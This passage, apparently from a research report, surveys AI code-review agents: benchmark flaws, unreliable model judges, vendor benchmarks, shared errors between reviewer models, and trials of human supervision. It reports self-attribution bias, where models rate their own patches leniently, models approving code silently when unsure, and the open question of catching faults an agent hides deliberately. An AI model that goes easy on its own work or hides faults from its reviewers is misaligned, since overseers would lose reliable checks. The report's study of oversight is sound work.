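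Some of CR-Bench-v2's tasks may also be impossible because they blame the wrong pull request. Like Yang and colleagues, the researchers traced bugs through the history of the changed lines, a method that can wrongly blame a harmless clean-up. They kept only cases where all the lines led to a single pull request. Yang and colleagues threw out 37% of their own cases when they checked for such mistakes. If the same share of CR-Bench-v2's tasks were faulty, a perfect reviewer would score 63%, and the best systems would have found a little over half of the bugs that could be found. The true share is probably smaller because the researchers required a single pull request. The word "verified" in the benchmark's name refers to SWE-bench Verified's checks of the original tasks, so it doesn't rule out these mistakes.

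c-CRAB's results depend most on its standard. Half of CRBugBench's bugs also come from human review comments, but only from comments about bugs, and Claude Opus 5 found about 80% of them. On c-CRAB, no agent passed more than 38.1% even of the tests that run the code. Part of the gap may come from c-CRAB's older models and from its extra step, in which a coding agent has to turn the review comment into a working fix.

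The number of comments affects the results too. On c-CRAB, Claude Code posted 7.3 comments per pull request and Codex posted 1.8, yet both passed the same share of the tests that run the code. Claude Code scored higher overall only because it passed more of the tests that inspect the source text.

A score of about a third is therefore a poor estimate of what a current agent can do on popular open-source projects. It is a better estimate for private code, where at least one of the four strongest models in Yang and colleagues' study seems to have found fewer than half of the bugs.

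### How reliable the model judges are

Most of these benchmarks use language models to grade the reviews. Models seem to do this well when judging whether a comment describes a particular known bug. In CRBugBench, the three model judges agreed with one another (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) even more closely than with the researchers. In CR-Bench-v2, the detection rate for GPT-5.2 with self-criticism ranged from 32.2% to 34.5% depending on the judge. The choice of judge therefore explains very little of the gap between the two benchmarks.

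Judges are much less reliable when they have to decide whether a comment is useful. When GPT-5 mini wrote comments without self-criticism, GPT-5.4 judged 95.5% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%. Gemini Code Assist's usefulness rate of 78.0% is the average of three judges' rates: 98.1%, 77.7% and 58.1%.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the usefulness rate. The standard prompt in CR-Bench-v2 tells the judge to call a comment noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful, which favours a high rate. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 rated 99.4% of the comments by GPT-5.2 with self-criticism as useful. With a prompt meant to be more lenient, the figure for the same comments fell to 53.0%.

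Human labels aren't fully reliable here either. Three experienced developers labelled 60 of the comments, and each pair agreed on 48% to 75% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7%, which makes it about as good as another developer. Where it differed, it often labelled a hit as only a valid suggestion, so the detection rates may be slightly too low.

Even a list of bugs that maintainers fixed can be disputed. When Paina and colleagues audited PROBE's answer key, a model rejected 17 of 100 sampled bugs as incorrect and a human check rejected 12. Only 6 bugs were rejected by both. Tests avoid this kind of disagreement during marking, but a person or a model still has to write them. GPT-5.2 wrote the tests in c-CRAB.

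### Benchmarks run by vendors

Companies that sell review agents also publish benchmarks, and their designs differ even more. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* compares seven of these benchmarks. Qodo sells a review agent and recommends its own benchmark most strongly, but it describes the methods in useful detail.

Qodo injected 580 faults into 100 merged pull requests. Recall on these faults is easy to calculate because they are all known, but planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones developers make by accident. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models and found an F1 of 0.847 on synthetic samples and 0.066 on real pull requests. The size of the changes may explain part of that drop, since F1 was also 15 times as high on small diffs as on large ones.

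Greptile, another vendor, tested products on 50 historical pull requests, each with one known bug, and counted how many bugs each product caught. False alarms did not lower a product's score, so a product could raise it by commenting on everything. Qodo cites a catch rate of 82%.

Augment Code, a competitor, reused the same 50 pull requests, but added missing issues to the answer key and counted wrong comments (Utture, 2025, *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*). Greptile's product now had a recall of 45%, and Augment's own product came first with 55%. The additions were reasonable, because many of the pull requests contained more than one real issue. But Augment's staff chose them and checked them against the output of the tools under test. The products had also changed between the two tests, so the answer key can't explain the whole difference in results.

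Martian, which does not sell any of the products it ranks, counts the comments that developers act on in public pull requests. CodeRabbit, one of the ranked vendors, advertises that it placed first for recall. Recall is the share of bugs a product finds, but nobody knows how many bugs these pull requests contain, so Martian uses the number of acted-on comments instead. The products also review different projects, so one whose customers write code with more bugs could have more of its comments acted on without being better at finding bugs.

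CodeRabbit also keeps a set of 25 difficult pull requests with planted errors, which it uses to decide whether a new model is ready for its product. Its engineers adjusted their prompts for GPT-5.1 after seeing where the model failed on this set. Adjusting prompts this way is sensible product development, but the resulting score partly measures how well the prompts fit those 25 cases.

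## When one agent checks another: shared and independent errors

A review agent that misses 30% of defects can still be a very useful second checker if it catches defects that the first checker misses. If both miss the same defects, the company pays for a second review that adds no protection. Benchmarks mostly score each reviewer alone, so their recall figures don't show how many more defects a second reviewer would catch.

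### The case for agent reviewers

The main argument for agent reviewers is that people can't keep up. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the volume of code from autonomous systems quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Agents are much faster and cheaper. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort typically took about a minute to review a patch, at an average cost of less than a cent. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal pull request, and Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive, although those reactions don't account for bugs that the model missed.

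Agents also don't get tired. When Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it repeated its original verdict on every one. At low effort, however, it accepted six wrong patches without any reasoning before the verdict. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favour of replacing human inspection with agents, concedes that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, while a model may silently approve.

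Another argument for review is that finding a fault can be easier than avoiding it. The agent that writes the shop's discount rule has to get every case right, while a reviewer only has to find one order that the rule gets wrong. The idea is older than today's agents. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim on 212 tasks. Each task came from a real pull request that introduced a defect, which developers fixed in a later pull request after a median of 88 days. The agent saw only the original task, and hidden tests checked whether it completed the task and avoided the defect. Five models did both in 19.9% of cases on average. Given the defective code and a description of the defect, the same models fixed it in 91.2% of cases.

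So these agents can easily repair a defect once someone points it out, but they have more trouble noticing it. Telling them to look for problems helps some models. With a prompt to consider edge cases that the task doesn't mention, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 17.0% to 13.7%. A reviewer that only looks for faults probably has some advantage over the writer, but it can still miss most of the faults.

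### How many defects escape two reviewers

The number of escaped defects is

$$E = D \times m_1 \times m_2$$

where *D* is the number of defects in the changes, *m*₁ the share that the first reviewer misses, and *m*₂ the share of those that the second reviewer misses too. Suppose 100 changes contain 10 defects and every reviewer has a recall of 70%. The first reviewer then misses 3 defects, and the rest depends on the overlap:

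| Second reviewer | Finds, of the 3 missed | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Misses defects independently of the first | 2.1 (70%) | 0.9 |
| Partly misses the same defects | 1.2 (40%) | 1.8 |
| Misses exactly the same defects | 0 | 3 |

The last three reviewers would get the same score on a benchmark. One of them finds only 40% of what the first reviewer missed, but it also finds 83% of what the first reviewer found, which brings its overall score level with the other two.

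Reviewers can miss the same defects without sharing a weakness, because some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose five of ten defects are easy, with a recall of 95%, and five are hard, with a recall of 45%. Average recall is 70%, so the first reviewer misses 3 defects on average, almost all of them hard. The second reviewer finds only about half of those, and 1.5 escape. Using a second reviewer from a different company would not change this.

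A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 20% of correct changes by mistake, 36% of correct changes get at least one false alarm.

### Bugs that people caught and bugs they missed

CRBugBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, allows a rough test of whether agents' misses are independent of people's, because human reviewers had caught half of its bugs and missed the other half. If the misses were independent, an agent would find the same share of each half. But Claude Opus 5's recall was 79.6% on the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% on those they had missed, and all ten models showed a gap of 15 to 23 percentage points. Agents and people therefore tend to miss the same bugs, although the best agent still finds most of the ones that people miss.

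Faulty tasks may explain part of the gap. If all the unsound tasks (3 of the 40 that the researchers checked) were in the half whose bugs were found after merge, they would make up 15% of that half. Claude Opus 5's recall on the sound tasks in that half would then be about 76%, close to the figure expected if errors were independent.

The estimate that people and the agent together would catch about 82% of the bugs comes from this sum:

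$$50\% + 50\% \times 64.2\% = 82.1\%$$

The first 50% reflects the researchers' choice to include equal numbers of both kinds, not how good human reviewers are. Yang and colleagues note that they also found about equal numbers while building the benchmark, but that the balance can differ in projects with more or less thorough review.

The same calculation would give 75% for people and agent together if a team's reviewers caught 30% of its bugs, and 89% if they caught 70%. Both figures depend on the agent still finding 64.2% of the bugs people miss, although more careful reviewers would leave harder ones behind. They also depend on developers acting on every correct comment, and on people reviewing just as carefully when they know an agent is checking too. The 82.1% therefore doesn't predict what a real team would catch.

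### Pooling several reviews

If one review misses bugs, a company can run several and combine them. Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The mixed panel consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which have similar recall on their own. Recall here is within the top five findings, averaged over both kinds of public task:

| Setup | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | $1.77 |
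| One review, improved by a second agent | 60% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 61% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models | 60% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by the same model | 62% | $9.77 |

Mixing models did not clearly work better than repeating one model, since the one-point difference between the two panels of three is well within the margin of error. Three fully independent reviews with a recall of 57% each would together find about 92% of the bugs, so the reviews in both panels were far from independent.

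The shortfall measures overlap only indirectly, because an orchestrating agent merged the three reviews into one list of three or four findings and may have dropped correct findings that only one reviewer made. The mixed panel's lists were slightly shorter (an average of 3.4 findings, compared with 3.9), which fits this explanation. A company that kept every finding might gain more from mixing models, but its developers would have more false alarms to read.

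None of these panels included Claude Opus 5. In pairwise comparisons by Yang and colleagues, switching to Claude Opus 5 led to regressions of at most 1.2%. These were presumably bugs that the other model had found and Claude Opus 5 missed. If so, following a Claude Opus 5 review with a second review by one of the other models would find almost no additional bugs.

Repeating a review may add even less when the agent only accepts or rejects a patch. According to Shen and colleagues, about 16.7% of agents' patches for Django that pass SWE-bench's tests are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepts 45% of wrong patches, so it would accept about 7.6 wrong patches for every 100 submitted. An independent second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce that to about 3.5. A second run of the same model would leave it at 7.6 if the verdicts never changed. None changed in the 20 repeated reviews,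 but with so few repeats, the true share of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

A panel that decides by majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Code review doesn't need a vote, because one reviewer's finding is enough if a test confirms it.

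### Agents that review their own code

According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI uses the same Codex model to write code and to review it. This could make reviews worse, because the model might be lenient towards its own work or might miss an error for the same reason it made the error.

Leniency depends mostly on how the company sets up the review. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate how correct the patches were. The ten models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers measured how often a patch that passes the tests got a higher rating than one that fails, where 0.5 would be guessing:

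| When the model rates its patch | Score |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In answer to a follow-up question | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches. In a related test with insecure patches, telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. Starting a new session for the review therefore seems to remove most of the leniency with almost no extra effort.

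The incorrect patches in this experiment failed the benchmark's own tests, so many of them were probably quite obviously wrong. The 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that a new session makes a model a near-perfect reviewer. When Shen and colleagues used patches that had passed those tests, Claude models accepted nearly half or more of the incorrect ones.

Models may also appear to prefer their own code when they actually prefer a certain style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short programming tasks. When only one solution had a docstring (a description at the top of a function), a Claude model chose the documented solution 84% of the time if it had written one of the two, and 76% of the time if other models had written both. After the researchers removed such surface differences, no model showed a significant preference for its own code. An agent that documents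 its code well may therefore get an easier review from any model, whether or not the code works.

Patel and colleagues had agents review and revise their own patches. After self-review, Claude Opus 5 completed the task and avoided the later defect in 35.8% of the 212 cases, up from 24.5%. But its overall completion rate fell from 77.8% to 68.4%, because some of its revisions broke working code. GPT-5.6 Sol improved less on the first measure, from 18.4% to 24.1%, and its overall completion rate fell further, from 84.4% to 69.8%. A company could limit this damage by rerunning its tests after the review, or by having the reviewer report faults without editing the code.

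### A second model from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a repeated review by the same model with a review by a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short texts in Korean, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. A new session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Claude session raised the total to 64, while adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85.

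GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 errors that the first Claude session had missed (31%), while the second Claude session found only 8 (9%). But GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that the first session had found (63%), so even models from different companies missed many of the same errors.

The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer, not because it is a different model. On the 29 texts for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On the ten pieces of code, the Claude reviews scored slightly higher than the GPT-5.4 reviews when the score included precision.

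The measurements are also weak. A program decided which errors each review had found, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. Two thirds of the reviews in the first set of Claude sessions were in English, so the program probably undercounted the errors Claude found. Song also could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output. The experiment is a reason to try a second model, but it doesn't show that a different model is better at finding bugs in code.

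### Mistakes that most models make

Studies outside code review give stronger evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong. Song puts the share at about 60% for one large collection of tests. Agreement was higher between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. If this holds for code, reviewers will miss fewer bugs as they improve, but a larger share of the bugs they miss will be the same.

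In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), 12 models from four families checked their own and one another's solutions. They were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. The more alike two models were, the more likely one was to accept the other's wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same tendency on medical image questions. All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was in general.

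The effect varies between models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on difficult mathematics, GPT-5 was better at catching its own errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro was. All three models tested were best at catching the errors of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, which could not identify the errors of the other two. A cheaper, weaker model may therefore be a poor reviewer of a stronger coding agent's work.

There are also signs that agents make the same errors when they write code. In one task from Patel and colleagues, the agent had to change the order of two steps in a Python library. One step runs a user-supplied function that often returns a generator, an object whose values can be read only once. In the new order, the library reads the values twice and gets nothing the second time. All eleven models in the study missed the one-line fix, which was to store the values before reading them.

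Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review three extra patches at three effort settings each, and all 27 reviews accepted the patch. Two of the three patches were wrong by the study's corrected labels. If the nine combinations of model and effort had made their mistakes independently, the chance of all nine accepting both wrong patches would have been about 1 in 20,000. The labels may be too strict, in which case the reviewers were right to accept both patches. Otherwise, changing the model size or effort within the Claude 5.5 family would not have caught these faults.

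Song proposes an experiment that would separately vary the model that writes the code, the model that reviews it and the context. No known study has done this with current agents and the accidental bugs in their pull requests, so it is unclear how much a company gains by using a different model for review. These studies also don't show how well a review agent would catch faults that a coding agent hid deliberately.

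Running the code is a more promising way to avoid shared errors, because the result doesn't depend on either model's judgment of the code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) studied when a weaker model can judge a stronger agent's patches. Given results from the official hidden tests, a weak reviewer could tell real defects from false alarms. A company has no such tests for new work, so the researchers also tried automatically generated ones. They used a generated test only if it failed on the code before the patch, since one that already passes can't show that the patch fixed anything. For the discount fix, a test with a 100-euro order qualifies, but one with a 150-euro order doesn't because it passes even without the patch.

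The researchers do not yet consider this method reliable enough for real use. Generated tests can also repeat a mistake in the code they check. If a model misinterprets a discount that starts at 100 euros as one that starts above 100 euros, it will write a test that passes only if a 100-euro order costs the full price.

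## Controlled experiments with human supervisors

A person who reads an agent's code might catch mistakes that several AI models share. An experiment could measure how many most directly by having a person approve or reject a random half of the changes that a review agent has passed, merging the other half unread, and counting the defects that get through in each half. No known experiment has done this. Existing trials mostly compare people who have AI help with people who don't, so they can show how AI affects a person's speed, attention and results, but they give only indirect evidence of what the person adds to the AI.

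### METR's 2025 trial

Early experiments found large gains from coding assistants. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, traces the most repeated figure, 55% faster work with GitHub Copilot, to a single exercise in which 95 developers built a small web server. A later field experiment in three organisations found a gain roughly half as large.

In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took two hours on average, including any revisions after a colleague's review, so developers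 gained little by submitting careless work.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 min |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 min |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 min |
| Measured | 119 min |

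Because a coin flip decided when developers could use AI, the slowdown can't be explained by their saving it for their hardest tasks. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. This is fairly weak evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but strong evidence that it did not save them the 20% they believed it had.

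Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the study used models from the first half of 2025.

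The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant to supervision. They directed the AI themselves and recorded their own hours, yet they were wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. A company that asks its developers whether AI saves them time may get a confident wrong answer. The trial measured time, not defects, so it didn't test whether developers also misjudge the correctness of AI-written code.

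### Why the follow-up gave no reliable estimate

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

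METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

This kind of selection can hide a very large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 100 minutes each by hand and 95 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total time by 69%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

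Other problems made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were mostly long ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it was. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) also notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

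METR now thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its raw figures understate the gain, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The figures could also overstate the gain. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an author of the first trial, who points out that heavy AI use may make people worse at programming without it, which would increase the measured speedup even if the AI had not improved.

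*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), tried to estimate how much the selection matters. The pooled data show a 6% speedup, which rises to 12% for tasks on which developers expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This gave a speedup of about 20%, which TFD presents as a rough illustration, not a best guess. The true figure could be much higher, since a task that shrinks from 20 hours to 2 may have no counterpart among the tasks developers submitted.

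METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or for none. The last option would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part.

### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how people review code when they already have an AI review of it. Yang and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning against trusting such reviews too much.

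The 29 participants, almost all of them working developers, completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, from 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the 12 programs. For each program, a participant started from nothing, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but told participants that an AI had generated them. Participants could keep, change or delete the comments they received and add their own.

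| | No review provided | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Participants who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional ones from GPT-4 an average of 1.6. The AI reviews saved no time, since participants had to read and check the comments. The differences in time and confidence were small enough to be due to chance.

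Only 14 of the 48 planted issues affected what a program does. The others were problems such as duplicated code or wrong documentation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about dangerous bugs, and the usual summary, that AI reviews helped people find minor issues but not serious ones, is a little misleading.

The experiment also could not rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers' regression is consistent with GPT-4's review doing anything from roughly halving to roughly doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. If people find an issue half the time on their own, they might find it between about 33% and 66% of the time with GPT-4's review.

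Even so, participants probably searched less thoroughly when they had GPT-4's review. That review already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If people had searched as well as they did alone, and had missed issues independently of GPT-4, the two together would have found

$$1 - (1 - 0.50)(1 - 0.42) = 71\%$$

The actual figure was 50%. Participants kept about 7.1 of GPT-4's issues per review and added about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 when they started without GPT-4's issues. They also tended to comment on lines GPT-4 had already flagged. Some of this is harmless, because an issue already on the list doesn't need reporting again. People and GPT-4 may also have found the same easy issues, which would lower the total even if people searched just as hard.

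The experiment therefore casts doubt on the estimate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch about 82% of the bugs in CRBugBench, because the estimate assumes that people review just as carefully alongside an agent.

The poor result for GPT-4's reviews doesn't apply to current review agents. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and got a one-sentence prompt, while a current agent can search the codebase and run the program. Participants kept nearly all the comments in the complete review, which suggests they would also accept most of a better agent's correct findings. The complete review contained no wrong comments, so this result doesn't show whether participants would reject them. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but nobody independently checked how many were valid, so they could have kept them because the comments were good or because they trusted GPT-4 too much.

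Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review. This would prevent the AI from steering their attention, but it would save no time, and the experiment did not test it. But Tufano and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 85 participants, in which comments already on the page helped reviewers find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

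### Extending code written with AI help

He et al. cite one controlled experiment on whether supervised AI code that passes review still causes trouble for the next developer. It found no such penalty.

That experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), used a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, developers added a feature to it, producing 76 valid solutions, 39 with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions without AI. Most participants in both phases were professionals.

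Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, since its confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly either.

These results rule out a very large penalty but not a moderate one. An extra 38 minutes would be a slowdown of more than 20%. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 developers in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 developers, that chance was about 57%, and the chance of detecting a small effect was 17%. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

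The random assignment also covered only the second phase. It decided which developer extended which solution, so the two groups in that phase should have been similar. In the first phase, Borg and colleagues let developers work with or without AI as they preferred, to reduce the risk that they would break the rules. The AI users included more Java beginners and fewer experts. A statistical adjustment for Java skill reduces this problem, but other differences between the groups may remain.

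The same weakness affects the experiment's other well-known result, that AI users finished the first phase 30.7% faster, because developers who like AI tools may differ in other ways from those who avoid them. If the speedup is real, it doesn't contradict METR's first trial, since these participants were new to a small application while METR's developers knew their large projects well.

The AI users worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an agent. Only solutions that passed acceptance tests advanced to the second phase. Because the experiment covered tested code whose author had directed the AI, the result may not hold for code that an agent wrote alone and nobody read. However, the solution with the highest quality score in the first phase came from an advanced Java developer who let an agent do most of the work and steered it like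 a new colleague. That is only one case, and it depended on a person who could tell when the agent needed steering.

Borg and colleagues' result fits Pan and colleagues' finding that agents work about as well on their own code as on human code if the code passes the earlier tests. However, Borg and colleagues followed the code through only one further change.

### Understanding and the skill to check code

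Human approval is less useful if using AI makes people worse at judging code. Borg and colleagues identify this as a risk for future research to study, since their experiment measured the code and not what the developers had learned.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. He and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and others, as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership.

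A developer can understand one program less well without losing skill in general. In the online shop, a developer who writes the discount fix by hand might search for other uses of the rule and learn that the refund code has its own copy. A developer who lets an agent write the fix may never learn this and will then be a worse judge of the agent's pull request, but could still find faults in code they take the time to study. A company could deal with this gap in knowledge by having someone who knows the refund code review the change.

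A general loss of skill would be harder to fix because it would affect every review, but the evidence for it is thinner. He and colleagues say that long reliance on AI can erode the ability to check its output, but they cite a conceptual framework for this rather than a trial. METR's follow-up shows that many developers dislike working without AI, but that doesn't mean they do it badly.

An experiment on lasting effects on skill would have to assign developers to work with or without AI for months, then have all of them look for known bugs without it. Participants would probably refuse or break the rules, as they did in METR's trial. An easier experiment would vary how developers use AI, for example by requiring half of them to explain each change before they approve it.

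### How large a trial of human approval would need to be

A trial of human approval would avoid METR's recruitment problem because nobody would have to give up AI. Agents could write and review all the code in both groups, and only the final human approval would differ.

It would need far more cases than the experiments above. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

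$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

changes, where *p*₁ is the share of merged changes with a defect when no person approves them and *p*₂ the share when a person does. If human approval cut that share from 4% to 2%, the trial would need about 1,140 changes in each group. If better agents had already lowered it to 0.8% and human approval halved it again, the trial would need about 5,800.

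A single company could supply that many. The firm that He and colleagues studied produced about 7,000 pull requests a month on average. The defects would take longer to appear. In the tasks that Patel and colleagues collected, developers fixed the defects after a median of 88 days, and by then the company may have switched to a newer model.

Few companies would merge a random half of the changes to their payment code without human review, so a trial that randomly removed this review would mostly cover low-risk changes. For consequential changes, a company could still require human approval for all of them and record each defect that a person finds after the review agent has passed the change. This would directly count the defects that human reviewers catch and the agent misses, but not those that both miss. Reviewers should see the agent's comments only after writing their own, so that the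 comments don't influence where they look.

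## Records from inside companies

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers, asking them to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output as merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026 it had reached the target, and nearly a third of its pull requests were getting no human review. A study by He and colleagues, who had access to the company's records for the whole period, shows in unusual detail how code review changes when agents take over most of the coding.

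### Comparing developers with their own past

The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and include usage logs from the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The main estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of them used AI at some point and 113 never did.

The early adopters already produced far more pull requests than their coworkers before they had any AI help, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use did not change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

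Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who don't change their habits go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more pull requests. A regression does the same for all developers at once:

$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

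*y* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opens in month *t*, *α* is that developer's usual level, *δ* covers whatever affects everyone in that month (such as holidays), *A* is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is unexplained variation. Using AI multiplies the number of pull requests by *e* to the power *β*.

The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' output. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports this assumption. But if some developers decided to work harder in the same month that they first tried AI, the method would attribute the extra output to AI.

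### Twice the output after ten months

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. How much of this increase came from AI depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Growth in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Company average, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Developers and their own past, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 times |
| The same, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 times |
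| Average since adoption, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 or 1.18 times |

He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. The last row shows results from two stricter methods, both small enough to be due to chance. The researchers argue that these methods understate the gain because it grows with use, and because the methods count the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a change over time unrelated to AI. Their argument is plausible, but the size of the effect remains much less certain than its direction.

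Output barely changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, doubling after about nine months. The later growth is harder to interpret because more productive developers also use more AI, and the models improved over the same months. Claude Code spending per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 a month in April 2026, when it was about $19 per pull request.

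Developers don't seem to have split their work into more and smaller pull requests, even though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. It is still unclear how much the extra code achieved.

The gain also varied with the age of the repository (a separate codebase). Using AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older ones was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But the result fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed down developers on mature projects. If a company's payment and account systems are mostly old code, AI may help least with the systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

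He and colleagues also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Engineers may use AI most in weeks when they have a lot of code to write anyway, so the true effect could be smaller.

### Human review fell behind

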